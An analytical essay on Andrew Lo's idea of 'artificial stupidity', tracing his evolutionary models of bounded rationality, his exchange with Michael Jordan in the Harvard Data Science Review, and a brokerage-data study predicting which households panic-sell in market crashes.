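# Andrew W. Lo's essay on artificial stupidity and his later work on AI financial advisers

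## Lo's idea before 2019 and the article he was answering

The financial economist Andrew W. Lo uses "artificial stupidity" to mean a computational model of human behaviour as it is, including its errors. Lo is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering. His MIT Sloan faculty profile, *Andrew W. Lo*, also lists him as a co-founder of AlphaSimplex Group, an investment firm. In the summer of 2019 he published a short commentary on the idea in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, in response to "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" by Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a post about the issue on the economics blog Conversable Economist, lists eleven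 comments on Jordan's article, including Lo's.

Lo uses "artificial stupidity" to mean an accurate model of how people blunder. In everyday use, the phrase is a jibe at machines that make mistakes, such as a spellchecker that changes a correct word to a wrong one. Lo's interest in such a model is practical, because an investor with a sensible portfolio can still ruin it by selling at the wrong moment, and software that models only the market cannot predict that.

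### Bounded rationality and adaptive markets

Most economic theory assumes that people know what they want, read their circumstances correctly and pick the best action open to them. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in the 1950s that real people cannot decide this way. Their information, time and computing ability are limited, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Simon called this condition bounded rationality and the settling "satisficing". Someone selling a house, for instance, may set a price in advance and take the first offer above it, without working out what a longer wait might bring.

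Predicting such a person takes more than the goals and circumstances that are enough to predict an optimiser. For the house seller, one also needs the reserve price, and preferably some account of where it came from. Economists pressed Simon on where such a threshold comes from, arguing that a person would seem to need to know what further search would turn up before knowing that it is not worth the trouble.

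Lo's reply is part of his adaptive markets hypothesis, which he put forward in 2004 and expanded into the book *Adaptive Markets* in 2017. Lo argues that people find the stopping point by trial and error rather than by calculation. They keep the rules of thumb that have worked for them and carry those rules into new surroundings, where they may work badly. Lo wanted to amend the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. He thinks of investors as competing, evolving populations. When conditions are stable and investors are well adapted, prices are close to efficient. After an abrupt change, investors keep following old habits and prices can be badly wrong. According to Finadium's *Bloomberg*, a report of one of his talks, Lo considers the older theory "incomplete" rather than wrong.

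If that is right, many financial mistakes are habits used in the wrong setting. A programmer might hope to write such mistakes down, but only if they are regular rather than purely random.

### Why error might be regular

Lo's main theoretical reason for thinking so comes from work with Thomas J. Brennan, then at Northwestern University's law school. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) try to derive several well-known lapses from natural selection alone. The most striking is probability matching. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and someone must guess a long series of tosses. Guessing heads every time is right 75 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess heads on about three quarters of the tosses and tails on the rest, which is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Experimenters have reported the same behaviour in ants, bees,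 fish, pigeons and primates, which Brennan and Lo take as a hint that it has a common and ancient origin.

Loss aversion, in their usage the tendency to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, looks just as orderly. Over two decades, Lo's business school gave its MBA students two hypothetical choices. The great majority took a certain $240,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $1 million, and nearly all took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1 million over a certain loss of $750,000. Together these two choices leave a student $10,000 worse off on average than the opposite pair would. The students did not behave this way when the stakes were small, so a model of the error has to account for the size of the sum as well as the person.

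Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, illustrate the argument with a nesting problem. Each animal lives for one generation and makes one decision, whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny generation the valley gives shade and water, so animals that nest there have three offspring, while those on the plateau have none. In a rainy generation the valley floods and the numbers are reversed. The probability of sun is 0.75. Every animal in a generation faces the same weather, and offspring inherit their parent's tendency to choose the valley.

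Call that tendency *f*, the probability of sun *p*, and the number of offspring from a successful nest *m*. In a large population a fraction *f* nests in the valley, so a sunny generation multiplies the population by *mf* and a rainy one multiplies it by *m*(1 − *f*). After *T* generations, *S* of them sunny, the population has grown by a factor of

(*mf*)^*S* × (*m*(1 − *f*))^(*T* − *S*).

Take the logarithm and divide by *T*. Over a long period the share of sunny generations, *S*/*T*, settles at *p*, and the growth rate per generation becomes

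ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this expression is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only when *f* = *p*, so the population that matches grows fastest. With *p* = 0.75 and *m* = 3, its log growth is about 0.54 per generation, so it multiplies by about 1.7 each time. A population that always picks the valley dies out in the first rainy generation.

Brennan and Lo also simulated the example, starting with ten animals in each of five groups. The table lists each group's final population, its average number of offspring per animal, and its long-run growth rate from the formula.

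| Tendency to choose the valley (*f*) | Average offspring per animal | Long-run log growth | Population after 25 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.54 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | 0.44 | 7,203,495 |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | extinction | 0 |

The average rises all the way down the table, and a single animal that cared only about its own expected offspring would choose the valley every time. Populations grow by multiplication, though, and one zero cancels everything before it. The all-valley group had reached nearly 16 million by generation thirteen, after a lucky streak with odds of roughly one in forty, and was gone in generation fourteen. (The groups cannot have shared the same weather in this simulation. In generation nine the 0.90 group shrinks by 70 per cent, as it would in rain, while the all-valley group triples. The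 final populations are best read as separate illustrations of the growth rates, and not as the result of a race.)

This result depends entirely on the nests sharing the same risk. If each nest had its own weather, about three quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation, and the all-valley group would outgrow the rest. Ruixun Zhang, who worked on a later version of the theory as a doctoral student in Lo's laboratory, told MIT Sloan that in such a case "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us." Brennan and Lo can thus explain both sensible and foolish behaviour with the same model, and they attribute the difference to the environment in which the behaviour evolved.

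The best value of *f* also depends on how severe failure is. If a badly placed nest yields one offspring instead of none, with everything else unchanged, the best value in Brennan and Lo's general formula rises from 0.75 to 1, and matching disappears. They count this flexibility in the model's favour, since experimenters do not always find matching. It also limits the model's use for Lo's later purpose, because deducing which mistakes people will make today would require knowing the risks their distant ancestors faced, and nobody has that data. The model is also deliberately simple, with animals that reproduce asexually, copy their parents exactly and decide only once. It provides reasonable grounds for expecting regular errors, but an adviser would need records of what investors have done to identify which clients will make them.

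The 2012 paper closes the gap that critics had found in Simon's work. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any correlation between an animal's choices and its reproductive success. Attention, memory and planning improve the correlation but impose a biological burden, so selection favours extra intelligence only until the burden outweighs the benefit. "Good enough" is then exactly the level of intelligence at which the population grows fastest, and no individual has to work out what that level is. Where the burden varies with the environment, several levels of intelligence can do equally well and coexist. An artificial stupidity built on this theory would presumably need to include more than one kind of investor.

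### A project, a column and a lecture

Lo and his colleagues at MIT were using the phrase "artificial stupidity" by the spring of 2014. They had given the name to a research project, with "tongues firmly in cheek", according to the programme notes for WealthTrack's *Andrew Lo* (2014), a television interview broadcast on 2 May 2014. They wanted to find out why investors make mistakes and to devise ways of correcting for those mistakes in portfolios. The project therefore already included both parts of Lo's later argument, the description of the error and the remedy.

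The notes also include figures from the Bogle Financial Markets Research Center and the research firm Morningstar. Over the previous fifteen years, investors in funds that hold large, fast-growing companies had earned about 2.5 percentage points a year less than the funds themselves. For bond funds the gap was 1.8 points. Investors can earn less than their fund because many buy after a rise and sell after a fall. WealthTrack adds that companies are no better, citing large American firms that had recently bought back their own shares at 99.8 per cent of the previous year's average price. That seems a weak example, because paying almost exactly the average suggests indifference to price, which is a milder fault than buying high. The fund figures are stronger evidence, but they are also averages over millions of people and don't show whether most investors lose a little or a few lose a great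 deal.

Four years later, Lo applied the idea to robo-advisers, programs that build and rebalance a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. His column *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity* appeared in the trade magazine *Risk*, and his publication list at MIT dates it to 20 July 2018. The line beneath the headline reads "Smarter algorithms can't stop us making bad investment decisions – yet". The "yet" matters because Lo wanted to improve robo-advisers, not get rid of them. A program can hold the right mix of shares and bonds and rebalance it on schedule for years, but that doesn't help if the client closes the account in a crash.

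He also gave talks under the title "Artificial Stupidity: The New AI and the Future of Fintech". Finadium reported that at a Bloomberg seminar he discussed "precision indexes", portfolios that software would fit to one person's income, expenses, age, health, tax bracket and attitude to risk. The report described the robo-advisers of the time as best used alongside a human adviser, while a precision index could run by itself, with adjustments only when needed.

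Lo gave the best-known version of the talk, a public lecture in Berkeley, on 3 December 2019, about five months after the essay came out, according to an events listing, Bay Area Science's *Artificial Stupidity* (2019). The abstract opens with the puzzle that machines had not replaced portfolio managers, financial advisers or bankers, even though finance already had automated trading, machine-learning models of credit risk and robo-advisers. Lo's explanation was that nobody had an algorithmic account of "human behavior as it is, rather than as it should be", and he promised only "first steps" towards one. According to an outline of the recording, Class Central's *Artificial Stupidity*, he began with cheap technology and personal indexes, moved on to "the missing link", and then covered satisficing, adaptive markets and what he called the "freakout factor", the habit some investors have of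 selling off their holdings in a crisis. By the end of 2019, Lo had a diagnosis, an evolutionary theory behind it and the beginnings of a dataset, but not yet the algorithm.

### Jordan's article

Jordan had first posted his article online in the spring of 2018, before the new journal formally published it. He objected to how people used the term "AI". He argued that most of what the public calls AI is machine learning, meaning algorithms that find patterns in data and use them to make predictions and help with decisions, such as detecting fraud or recommending products to shoppers. These systems have little in common with flexible human intelligence, and Jordan thought that talking as if they did distracted engineers from the harder problem of making large systems of data and people work safely.

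Jordan began with a story from his own family, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. Fourteen years earlier, when his wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk had risen to one in 20. They could find out through amniocentesis, but the test had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the figures to a British study from a decade before, and found that the hospital's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. He concluded that the spots were probably visual noise that the older machine had been too coarse to pick up. When he told the geneticist, she said that diagnoses had started to climb a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

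The timing of the rise in diagnoses is better evidence about the spots than one healthy baby, since a healthy baby was very likely even if the risk was one in 20. Jordan went on to estimate roughly that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis on the same day and that some babies had died needlessly. He used the story to illustrate a kind of failure that a more intelligent machine would not have prevented. The statistics were sound where they were collected, but the hospital applied them somewhere else. It lacked what database researchers call provenance, the record of where data came from and whether it still fits the case at hand.

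Jordan then divided the field into three. Human-imitative AI is the original 1950s ambition to build a machine with something like a human mind. Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to extend what people can do. For example, a search engine extends memory, and a translation program extends the range of people one can talk to. Intelligent infrastructure is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life on a large scale, as a well-designed medical or transport system might. The ultrasound was part of a badly designed system of this third kind.

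Many researchers assumed that human-imitative AI would eventually deliver augmentation and infrastructure as well. Jordan argued that success at imitating humans was neither sufficient nor necessary for either. He used self-driving cars to argue that it was not sufficient. A road network full of them would have to coordinate vast numbers of vehicles, and he thought it would look more like a far more complex version of air traffic control than a crowd of excellent artificial drivers. He argued that it was not necessary because chemical engineers learned to build factories without first creating an artificial chemist to design them. This historical argument is less rigorous, since a method that past engineers managed without might still be the quickest one for their successors, but it does put the burden of proof on those who would wait for a humanlike machine.

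Jordan also objected to imitating humans because we are poor models for some kinds of reasoning. He wrote that we have our "lapses, biases, and limitations" and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale that modern infrastructure demands. Brennan and Lo had said much the same about evolution seven years earlier. Jordan mentioned the lapses in passing, as a reason for engineers to look elsewhere for their models, but Lo proposed in his commentary to put them into an algorithm.

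## The 2019 essay and Jordan's reply

Lo called his commentary "Why Artificial Intelligence May Not Be As Useful or As Challenging As Artificial Stupidity". The journal launched on 2 July 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019), with the statistician Xiao-Li Meng as its founder and first editor. Jordan answered the commentators in "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", a rejoinder that Conversable Economist recommended to economists because of its title.

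Many of the commentators agreed with Jordan that talk of humanlike machines had drawn attention away from other problems. He named Lo and Brendan McCord as the two who disagreed, and thanked them for giving him a reason to explain more precisely what he wanted engineers to build.

### What Lo argued

Lo's argument starts from a mismatch between people and their surroundings. Jordan quotes his observation that the environment in which we now operate "differs significantly from that of the Neolithic Ice Age". (The dating is loose, because the last ice age was ending when the Neolithic began, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Brennan and Lo's nesting model suggests how such a mismatch could do harm, since habits that once kept a population growing may now lose investors money.

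Lo also writes that modern AI is "too powerful a set of tools to entrust to the likes of Homo sapiens". A powerful tool carries out a bad decision as efficiently as a good one. Lo's 2018 column on robo-advisers opens with conveniences of financial technology, such as automatic currency conversion abroad. The same technology also lets a frightened investor sell a lifetime's savings from a phone.

As Jordan describes Lo's plan, researchers would model people computationally, "including their frailties and lapses", and use the model to design algorithms and interfaces that help people think and decide somewhat better. Lo did not propose keeping AI away from the public or handing the decisions over to machines.

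The plan also assumes that people's mistakes are regular enough for a programmer to capture, which Brennan and Lo's theory gives some reason to expect. It further assumes that a model of a mistake helps someone prevent it. Jordan objected mainly to this second assumption, on which evolutionary theory has no bearing.

It is a little less clear how highly Lo ranked artificial stupidity. His title compares it with artificial intelligence on usefulness and difficulty, but qualifies both comparisons with "may". In a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised by MIT News, he wrote that "we should first conquer artificial emotion", because algorithms that capture human behaviour would let us build countermeasures "to protect us from ourselves". The abstract of his Berkeley lecture, published by Bay Area Science, explicitly identifies the missing ingredient in financial technology as something other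 than artificial intelligence. These are claims about what would be most useful next, at least in finance. Lo could still think that smarter machines are important and that the priorities would change as they improved.

The claim about difficulty is more surprising, since copying people's mistakes sounds easier than copying their intelligence. The only evidence Lo gives in the lecture abstract is that nobody had yet built such a model. That could be because the problem is hard, because few people had tried, or because firms earned more from other software.

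Another commentator, the statistician David Donoho, described much of the previous decade's progress as "recycled intelligence", in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes. He meant that software uses records of what people did when faced with a task to make new decisions that score about as well as theirs. Donoho warned that such software may be systematically wrong. A program trained to copy the trades of frightened investors, for example, would repeat their panicked trades. Lo's idea was unusual because he wanted to use similar records to recognise the panic early enough to do something about it.

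### Jordan's objections

Jordan accepted much of Lo's diagnosis. He called the remark about *Homo sapiens* a "nice turn of phrase" and agreed with the evolutionary point behind it. People evolved without large datasets, he wrote, and when they meet one they tend to see patterns in chance and confuse correlation with causation. He also quoted with approval another commentator, Maria Fasli, who wrote that "despite our flaws, we are pretty good decision makers". The two views are compatible, because Fasli meant our ability to apply lessons from one problem to a quite different one, and a person can be good at that but bad at judging large numbers of correlations.

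Jordan was less impressed by Lo's proposal. Designing software around people's weaknesses was already familiar in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines. He called Lo's version "perfectly reasonable" but "just intelligence augmentation, described differently", and said one might call it "stupidity mitigation".

That is a fair description of Lo's purpose, but it fits his method less well. A search engine, Jordan's standard example of augmentation, carries out the user's request. An adviser built on Lo's plan would sometimes have to resist a request because the client would probably regret it. It would also contain a model of a human being, which is closer to the human-imitative AI that Jordan did not want as the field's main goal. Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti had warned in their commentary that machines that imitate people inherit their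 limits, and Jordan agreed. Lo wanted a program to reproduce some of those limits on purpose, so that the rest of the system could work around them.

Jordan's more serious objection, made in one sentence, was that modelling a susceptibility is a reasonable scientific project but "does not seem like the best path forward" for someone who wants to avoid the susceptibility. He did not describe a better path there, but a joke later in the rejoinder gives a good idea of it. He joked that West Coast researchers share his views on AI and East Coast researchers do not, and that this "accounts for all of the data" he has reviewed so far. An AI system of the time or a journalist might well have picked up the same silly correlation. Jordan blamed missing error bars, the statistical margins that would stop anyone from leaping to a conclusion after checking millions of such hypotheses.

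A hypothetical example from finance shows why this reply is strong. Suppose an analyst tests a million worthless trading signals and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. About 50,000 will pass. If the analyst divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, the expected number of false discoveries falls to 0.05. The correction works equally well whether the analyst is gullible or sceptical, so it doesn't require a model of the analyst.

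Lo could answer that the analyst still has to apply the correction, and that people who badly want a trading signal to be real often find reasons not to. Predicting when people will ignore a good tool requires some knowledge of people. But then the model of human error only supplements ordinary good design, which is a smaller role than Lo's title suggests.

The two men also disagreed about the history of AI. By Jordan's account, Lo thought that AI had once been a unified field, was now splintering because of its success, and would with luck reunite. Jordan instead recalled that machine learning, with help from statistics and optimisation, began to produce impressive results, and someone started calling the work "AI" because it sounded better. His best guess was that the label came from the public relations department of a Californian technology company. Academic AI researchers who had taken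 little interest in machine learning then found their discipline back in the news.

Their backgrounds may explain some of this. Lo took his idea of bounded rationality from Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and early AI together, which makes it easy to see the three as originally one field. Jordan came from statistics, optimisation and pattern recognition, and complained that neither AI nor human-computer interaction had shown much interest in those subjects.

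Jordan was equally unconvinced by Lo's remark that data science had emerged as "a very worthy competitor" to statistics. He knew of no data scientist who saw it that way. To him, data science brings statisticians together with researchers in databases and distributed computing. His ultrasound story supports this view, because preventing that mistake would have taken both kinds of expertise. Neither disagreement much affects the case for artificial stupidity, because Lo's claims about investors don't depend on his account of the history of AI.

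### Jordan's two-way markets

Jordan was also disappointed that Lo, a financial economist, had not discussed the economics. Jordan's original article had included what he called a "nod in the direction of microeconomics", and he had hoped Lo would develop it. He spent much of the rejoinder explaining the economics himself, mainly in reply to McCord, who had asked what could guide AI researchers if not the human brain.

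Jordan asks the reader to imagine Martian computer scientists looking at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They would notice human brains, but would struggle to work out how reasoning comes from around a hundred billion neurons connected in complicated ways. They might then notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Many people, each with a small part of the information, make this happen through local decisions, without a central planner. Jordan counts the whole system as intelligent because it adapts, works at small and large scales, and has kept going for thousands of years.

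Jordan wanted engineers to build new markets using the methods behind recommendation systems, not to replace computer science with markets. His main example is an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is harmless with few users, but with many it sends everyone down the same road and creates the jam they were trying to avoid. His solution is to let drivers who are in a hurry pay more for a faster route, while others take a slower one and save for another day.

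In an invented example, a thousand drivers want to reach the airport. The side road always takes 40 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it. If the app sends everyone down the main road, the trip takes 20 + 1,000/50 = 40 minutes, no faster than the side road. If only half of the drivers use the main road, they arrive in 30 minutes and the rest still take 40.

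The app could choose the 500 drivers for the main road at random, but many of them would be in no hurry. Suppose that saving ten minutes is worth $8 to half the drivers and $1 to the others. If the app charges $3 for the main road and gives the money to those who take the side road, the main road costs a driver $6 more than the side road. Only the hurried drivers will choose it, so the app doesn't need to know who they are. Each of them gets $8 worth of time for $3, while each patient driver receives $3 and arrives no later than before.

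Jordan emphasizes that last feature. He calls it "absurd" for technology companies to assume their computers should work out what users want by gathering as much data about them as possible. Our preferences depend on the moment and the circumstances, so no company could collect enough data, and people would not want one to try, since it would come close to prying into their private thoughts. In a two-way market, street segments bid for drivers, and drivers decide for themselves how rushed they are.

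Jordan still left some room for prediction. In his restaurant version, each side sees the other through a recommendation system, which uses data on a diner's tastes, budget and location to pick a few suitable places from tens of thousands. The software infers preferences well enough to make a shortlist, and the diner chooses from it. Jordan also thought that many of the decisions on which markets have historically relied do not "require very much of the human", and that software could mimic the simple ones. He was therefore willing to have machines model ordinary choices, but disagreed with Lo about modelling bad ones.

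Conversable Economist acknowledged many possible concerns about the proposal but found in it "an interesting force and plausibility". One concern comes from Lo's own adaptive markets hypothesis, which allows for prices to go badly wrong after an abrupt change. A market should be good at supplying restaurants, because people repeat the task daily under fairly stable conditions. Conditions in a financial crash are much less favourable. Jordan accepts that markets are imperfect and need regulation. He compares them to gravity, which sometimes brings down bridges but can't be ignored by any civil engineer.

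Jordan still held this view in 2025, when he objected on the podcast Thriving on Overload to the claim that AI would soon surpass all human intelligence, partly because "we don't really understand human intelligence" and the field of psychology is "just getting going". Lo's project doesn't require a full understanding of human psychology, just as a motor insurer can estimate which drivers are likely to crash without knowing much about their minds, so Jordan's remark need not count against it.

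### An investor who sells in a crash

Neither man tested the two proposals against each other, but there is an obvious case in Lo's field. An investor with a sensible mix of funds for a retirement twenty years away sells everything when share prices fall by a third in a month. Prices then recover, and she wishes she had held on.

A market treats her order as a statement of what she wants. She was in a hurry to get out and willing to accept a low price, much like the driver who pays for the faster road. Jordan wants systems to respect "in-the-moment" preferences, and hers was clear. But she also had a preference about her retirement, formed over years in calmer conditions, and an order to sell carries no information about it. On Lo's approach, the sale is an error that software might have predicted. The software could have warned her, slowed the order down, or put her in a less volatile mix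 of funds from the start.

An investor who regrets selling in a crash did not necessarily make a mistake. If prices had kept falling, she would have been glad she sold, although her decision and the information behind it would have been the same. An investor who has just lost a job may be right to sell even at the bottom. Lo's model therefore needs a definition of error that does not depend on what the market did next. It could count a sale as an error if it breaks the investor's earlier plan and her circumstances have not changed. That definition will sometimes be wrong too, because some investors discover in a crash how much loss they can stand.

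A defender of Jordan could try to solve the problem with another market, in which firms sell accounts that charge a penalty for sudden withdrawals and investors who distrust themselves choose one while they are calm. This would respect investors' choices without requiring anyone else to predict their behaviour. But an investor who wrongly believes she has steady nerves would not sign up. Lo wants to give her the accurate forecast of her own behaviour that she lacks.

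Jordan was worried about prying by technology companies in general, but the concern applies especially to a firm that can forecast when each client is likely to act rashly. The firm could use those forecasts to protect its clients, or to time its sales calls.

Defaults support Jordan's argument better than markets do, although he did not mention them. An employer can enrol all new staff in a pension scheme and let anyone who objects opt out. Contributions then come out of their pay automatically, before they can spend the money. Some staff would have joined anyway and others would have put it off for years, but the employer doesn't need to know which. The designer does rely on one piece of psychology, that people tend to leave things as they are, but this is far less than an algorithmic theory of human behaviour.

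Inertia won't stop a panic sale, because the investor has already decided to act. The closest equivalent is a compulsory pause, say a week between the order and the sale. A pause for everyone requires no forecast, but it hurts people who have good reason to sell. Suppose that 100 investors order a complete sale, that 30 of them would regret it, and that the pause saves those 30 an average of $1,000 each. A model correctly flags 20 of the 30 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 70. The table compares a pause for everyone with a pause for flagged investors only, again with invented figures.

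| Cost of the pause to each investor with good reason to sell | Net gain if everyone waits | Net gain if only flagged investors wait |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $26,500 | $19,500 |
| $200 | $16,000 | $18,000 |
| $600 | −$12,000 | $14,000 |

Making everyone wait is better when the pause does almost no harm, because the model misses ten people whom the general rule would have helped. The two policies do equally well when waiting costs about $167 per person. Opting out of a pension only requires filling in one form, so pension enrolment belongs near the top of the table, where Jordan's objection holds. Freezing someone's savings for a week during a crash could easily belong at the bottom, where a rule for everyone does more harm than good and a forecast is useful.

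The forecast has to be good for the pause to help. If the model flagged 30 of the 100 investors at random, it would catch about 9 who would regret selling and 21 who would not, and at a cost of $600 each the pause would lose $3,600 overall.

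## Predicting which investors will sell in a panic

Lo's most direct attempt to put artificial stupidity into practice is a forecast of panic selling that he built with four colleagues. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, they used records from one of the largest American brokerage firms to predict which households would sell nearly all their risky assets in the following month (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021). They then published the study in the *Journal of Financial Data Science* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2022).

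The firm supplied data on 653,455 accounts belonging to 298,556 households, covering January 2003 to December 2015. The researchers had a monthly snapshot of each account's holdings, every trade, and the details customers gave on their application forms, such as age, occupation and investing experience. The records are separate for each household, unlike the fund averages used in Lo's 2014 project.

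### What counts as a panic sale

Elkind and colleagues count a panic sale when, within one month, the value of a household's risky holdings falls by at least 90 per cent and its net sales come to at least 50 per cent of the holdings' starting value. The sales condition excludes portfolios that collapsed while their owners did nothing. Its threshold is lower because prices may fall before the owner sells. For example, if a $100,000 portfolio drops to $75,000 and the owner then sells everything, the sales amount to only 75 per cent of the starting value.

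By this rule, 26,852 households, or 9 per cent, made 36,374 panic sales in thirteen years, and about four in five of those households made only one. In an ordinary month, roughly 0.10 per cent of active households panic sold. The highest rate was 0.31 per cent (710 of 229,703 households) in October 2008, the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The authors call the ten months with the highest rates "crisis" periods and the panic sales in them "freakouts".

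The rule ignores prices and motives, so a family that sells its shares to buy a house when markets are calm counts as having made a panic sale. The ten crisis months contain 4,455 sales, only 12 per cent of the total, and the ordinary rate of 0.10 per cent would have produced about 2,300 in those months anyway. (The paper's demographic tables list 5,801 households that freaked out, more than the number of sales in the ten months, so the authors may have used a wider set of months there.) Crashes clearly set off extra selling, and the spikes remained when the authors tried looser thresholds. But most of the sales in the data happened outside a crisis, and many may have had nothing to do with fear.

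Lo has since given a much higher figure. On a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory, he said that "something like 4% to 5% of households" liquidate their equities completely when markets fall by more than 25 per cent. He attributed this to a study of about 600,000 brokerage accounts, but the figure is not in the paper and is hard to derive from it. Share prices fell for eighteen months, from October 2007 to March 2009. Five of those months are among the ten with the highest panic-selling rates, and their rates add up to 1.1 per cent. The other thirteen were each below about 0.133 per cent, so the total for the crash is under 2.9 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the firm drew its sample from accounts still active at the end of 2015, which excluded customers who had sold up and closed their accounts.

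### Who sold

Investors who rated their own experience as excellent made up 5.3 per cent of the sample but 10.6 per cent of those who freaked out. People who claimed excellent investment knowledge freaked out at 2.1 times the average rate, although those who claimed none also did so at 1.25 times the average. Investors in their late sixties freaked out at 1.4 times the average rate, and those in their late twenties at less than half of it. Married people, people with several dependents, the self-employed and those working in real estate were also more likely to freak out.

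The abstract also lists men among the investors more likely to panic, but the evidence for this is weak. Gender is missing for about 95 per cent of investors, and the difference between men and women in the crisis months was not statistically significant. The other personal details, apart from age, date from when the account was opened, so a customer listed as single may have married years ago. The differences between groups are also modest, and panic selling is rare. Only about 4 per cent of the self-described experts freaked out.

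Lo's explanation on the podcast was that "knowledge is a dangerous thing" when people react emotionally instead of using it. But in the simplest of the study's models, panic sales are associated with day trading and with holding options, so some of the experts may be active traders who left the market on purpose, which would fit his theory less well.

Others may have sold because they needed the money. In the Rational Reminder podcast episode *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors*, the researcher Patrick Adams discusses how high earners' incomes tend to fall along with the stock market, while commitments such as mortgages and childcare act like hidden debt. An estate agent with three children might sell in a crash because she has stopped earning commissions. That would fit the study's findings on occupation and dependents, and she would still need the money even if an adviser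 calmed her.

It is also unclear whether small investors are the main group at risk, as Lo suggested on the podcast. About 43 per cent of the panic sales involved portfolios worth less than $20,000, but the paper doesn't give the sizes of all households' portfolios for comparison. In *Who Sold During the Crash of 2008-9?*, Hoopes, Langetieg and colleagues used American tax returns and found that the extra selling after market turmoil was concentrated among older investors and those with the highest incomes. The two studies agree about age, but their findings on wealth may cover different accounts, since tax returns don't show sales inside retirement plans.

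### How well the models predicted

The researchers trained three models to predict whether a household would make a panic sale in the next month. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability, and the others were neural networks with five and fifteen hidden layers, which can pick up more complicated combinations. Each model received 507 numbers per household per month. These covered the customers' personal details, six months of portfolio history (balances, trades, and the proportions held in cash, options and very low-priced stocks) and a year of changes in the price, volatility and trading volume of the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

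After the researchers dropped months without enough history, 25,418,786 household-months remained, of which 33,226, or 0.131 per cent, contained a panic sale. A program that always answered "no" would be right 99.869 per cent of the time without identifying any panic sales, so the researchers trained the models on batches in which half the examples were panic sales and reported accuracy separately for months with and without one. They used 60 per cent of the households for training and the rest for testing. The last column of the table combines their accuracy figures with the 0.131 per cent rate.

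| Model | Panic sales caught | Other household-months correctly cleared | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 57.9% | 78.8% | 1 in 281 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 69.5% | 81.5% | 1 in 204 |
| Neural network, 15 layers | 70.8% | 79.0% | 1 in 228 |

The figures in the last column are much worse than the others because panic sales are so rare. About 1,307 occur in a million household-months, and the five-layer network catches 908 of them. It also wrongly flags 18.5 per cent of the other 998,693 household-months, which is nearly 185,000 false alarms. Even so, a flagged household is about ten times as likely to sell as an unflagged one. A stricter cut-off would raise fewer false alarms but miss more sellers, and the paper's chart of this trade-off only goes up to the point where 6 per cent of flags are correct.

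A flag is a little more likely to be correct in a crash. If the network had been equally accurate in October 2008, the firm would have had to contact about 43,000 of the sampled households to reach 490 of the 710 that sold. Whether contacting them is worthwhile depends on the cost. If preventing a sale saves a household $2,000 and one warning in ten works (both figures are invented), each warning is worth about $1 at 1 correct flag in 204. That would pay for an email but not a telephone call, let alone an account freeze.

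The models might do worse in a future crash, because the researchers divided their data by household rather than by date. The households used for testing were new to the models, but the training data covered the same months. Market conditions in a given month are the same for everyone, and a year of them is nearly enough to identify the month, so a model could learn that October 2008 was a bad time without learning what makes a crash frightening. The logistic regression's weights give some reason to suspect this. High volatility eight months earlier raises the predicted risk, while high volatility four months earlier lowers it, which is hard to explain psychologically. A better test would be to train the models on data through 2007 and test them on 2008.

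Some of the correct predictions that a household would not panic-sell were also easy. One input records whether a household has already left the market, and a household that has left has nothing to sell.

The study shows that liquidations are partly predictable, which supports Lo's assumption that financial mistakes follow regular patterns. It doesn't provide the algorithmic account of human behaviour that he called for in 2019, and the authors acknowledge that their data cannot show why investors panic.

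### Whether selling was a mistake

Elkind and colleagues calculated what each portfolio would have earned if the household had kept it until the date it returned to the market, to find out what the sellers had given up. Households that sold between May 2007 and February 2009 generally did better than if they had held, provided they returned within about 34 months. For example, a household that sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for fifteen months avoided a further loss of 17 per cent. Those that stayed out longer missed the recovery, and households that sold after February 2009 missed large gains, because prices rose for most of the next six years. The median seller earned nothing or lost a little while out of the market.

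The authors conclude that selling in a sustained decline can protect an investor's capital, much like a stop-loss rule, an instruction to sell once losses reach a set level. An experiment by the economist Chad Kendall supports the more general point. According to the American Economic Association's *Market rushes* (2020), he found that people often trade on their first instincts to beat other traders, and in his model this is sometimes the best strategy. A program that treats every sale in a crash as stupidity would sometimes give bad advice.

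Staying out of the market is harder to defend than selling. By the end of 2015, 30.9 per cent of panic sales had not been followed by a return to risky assets. A household counts as having returned only when its portfolio is back to half its former value and it has bought back at least half of what it sold, so this group includes some cautious investors who went back with less. It also includes people who sold in late 2015 and had only a few months to change their minds. Among those who returned, 58.5 per cent were back within five months.

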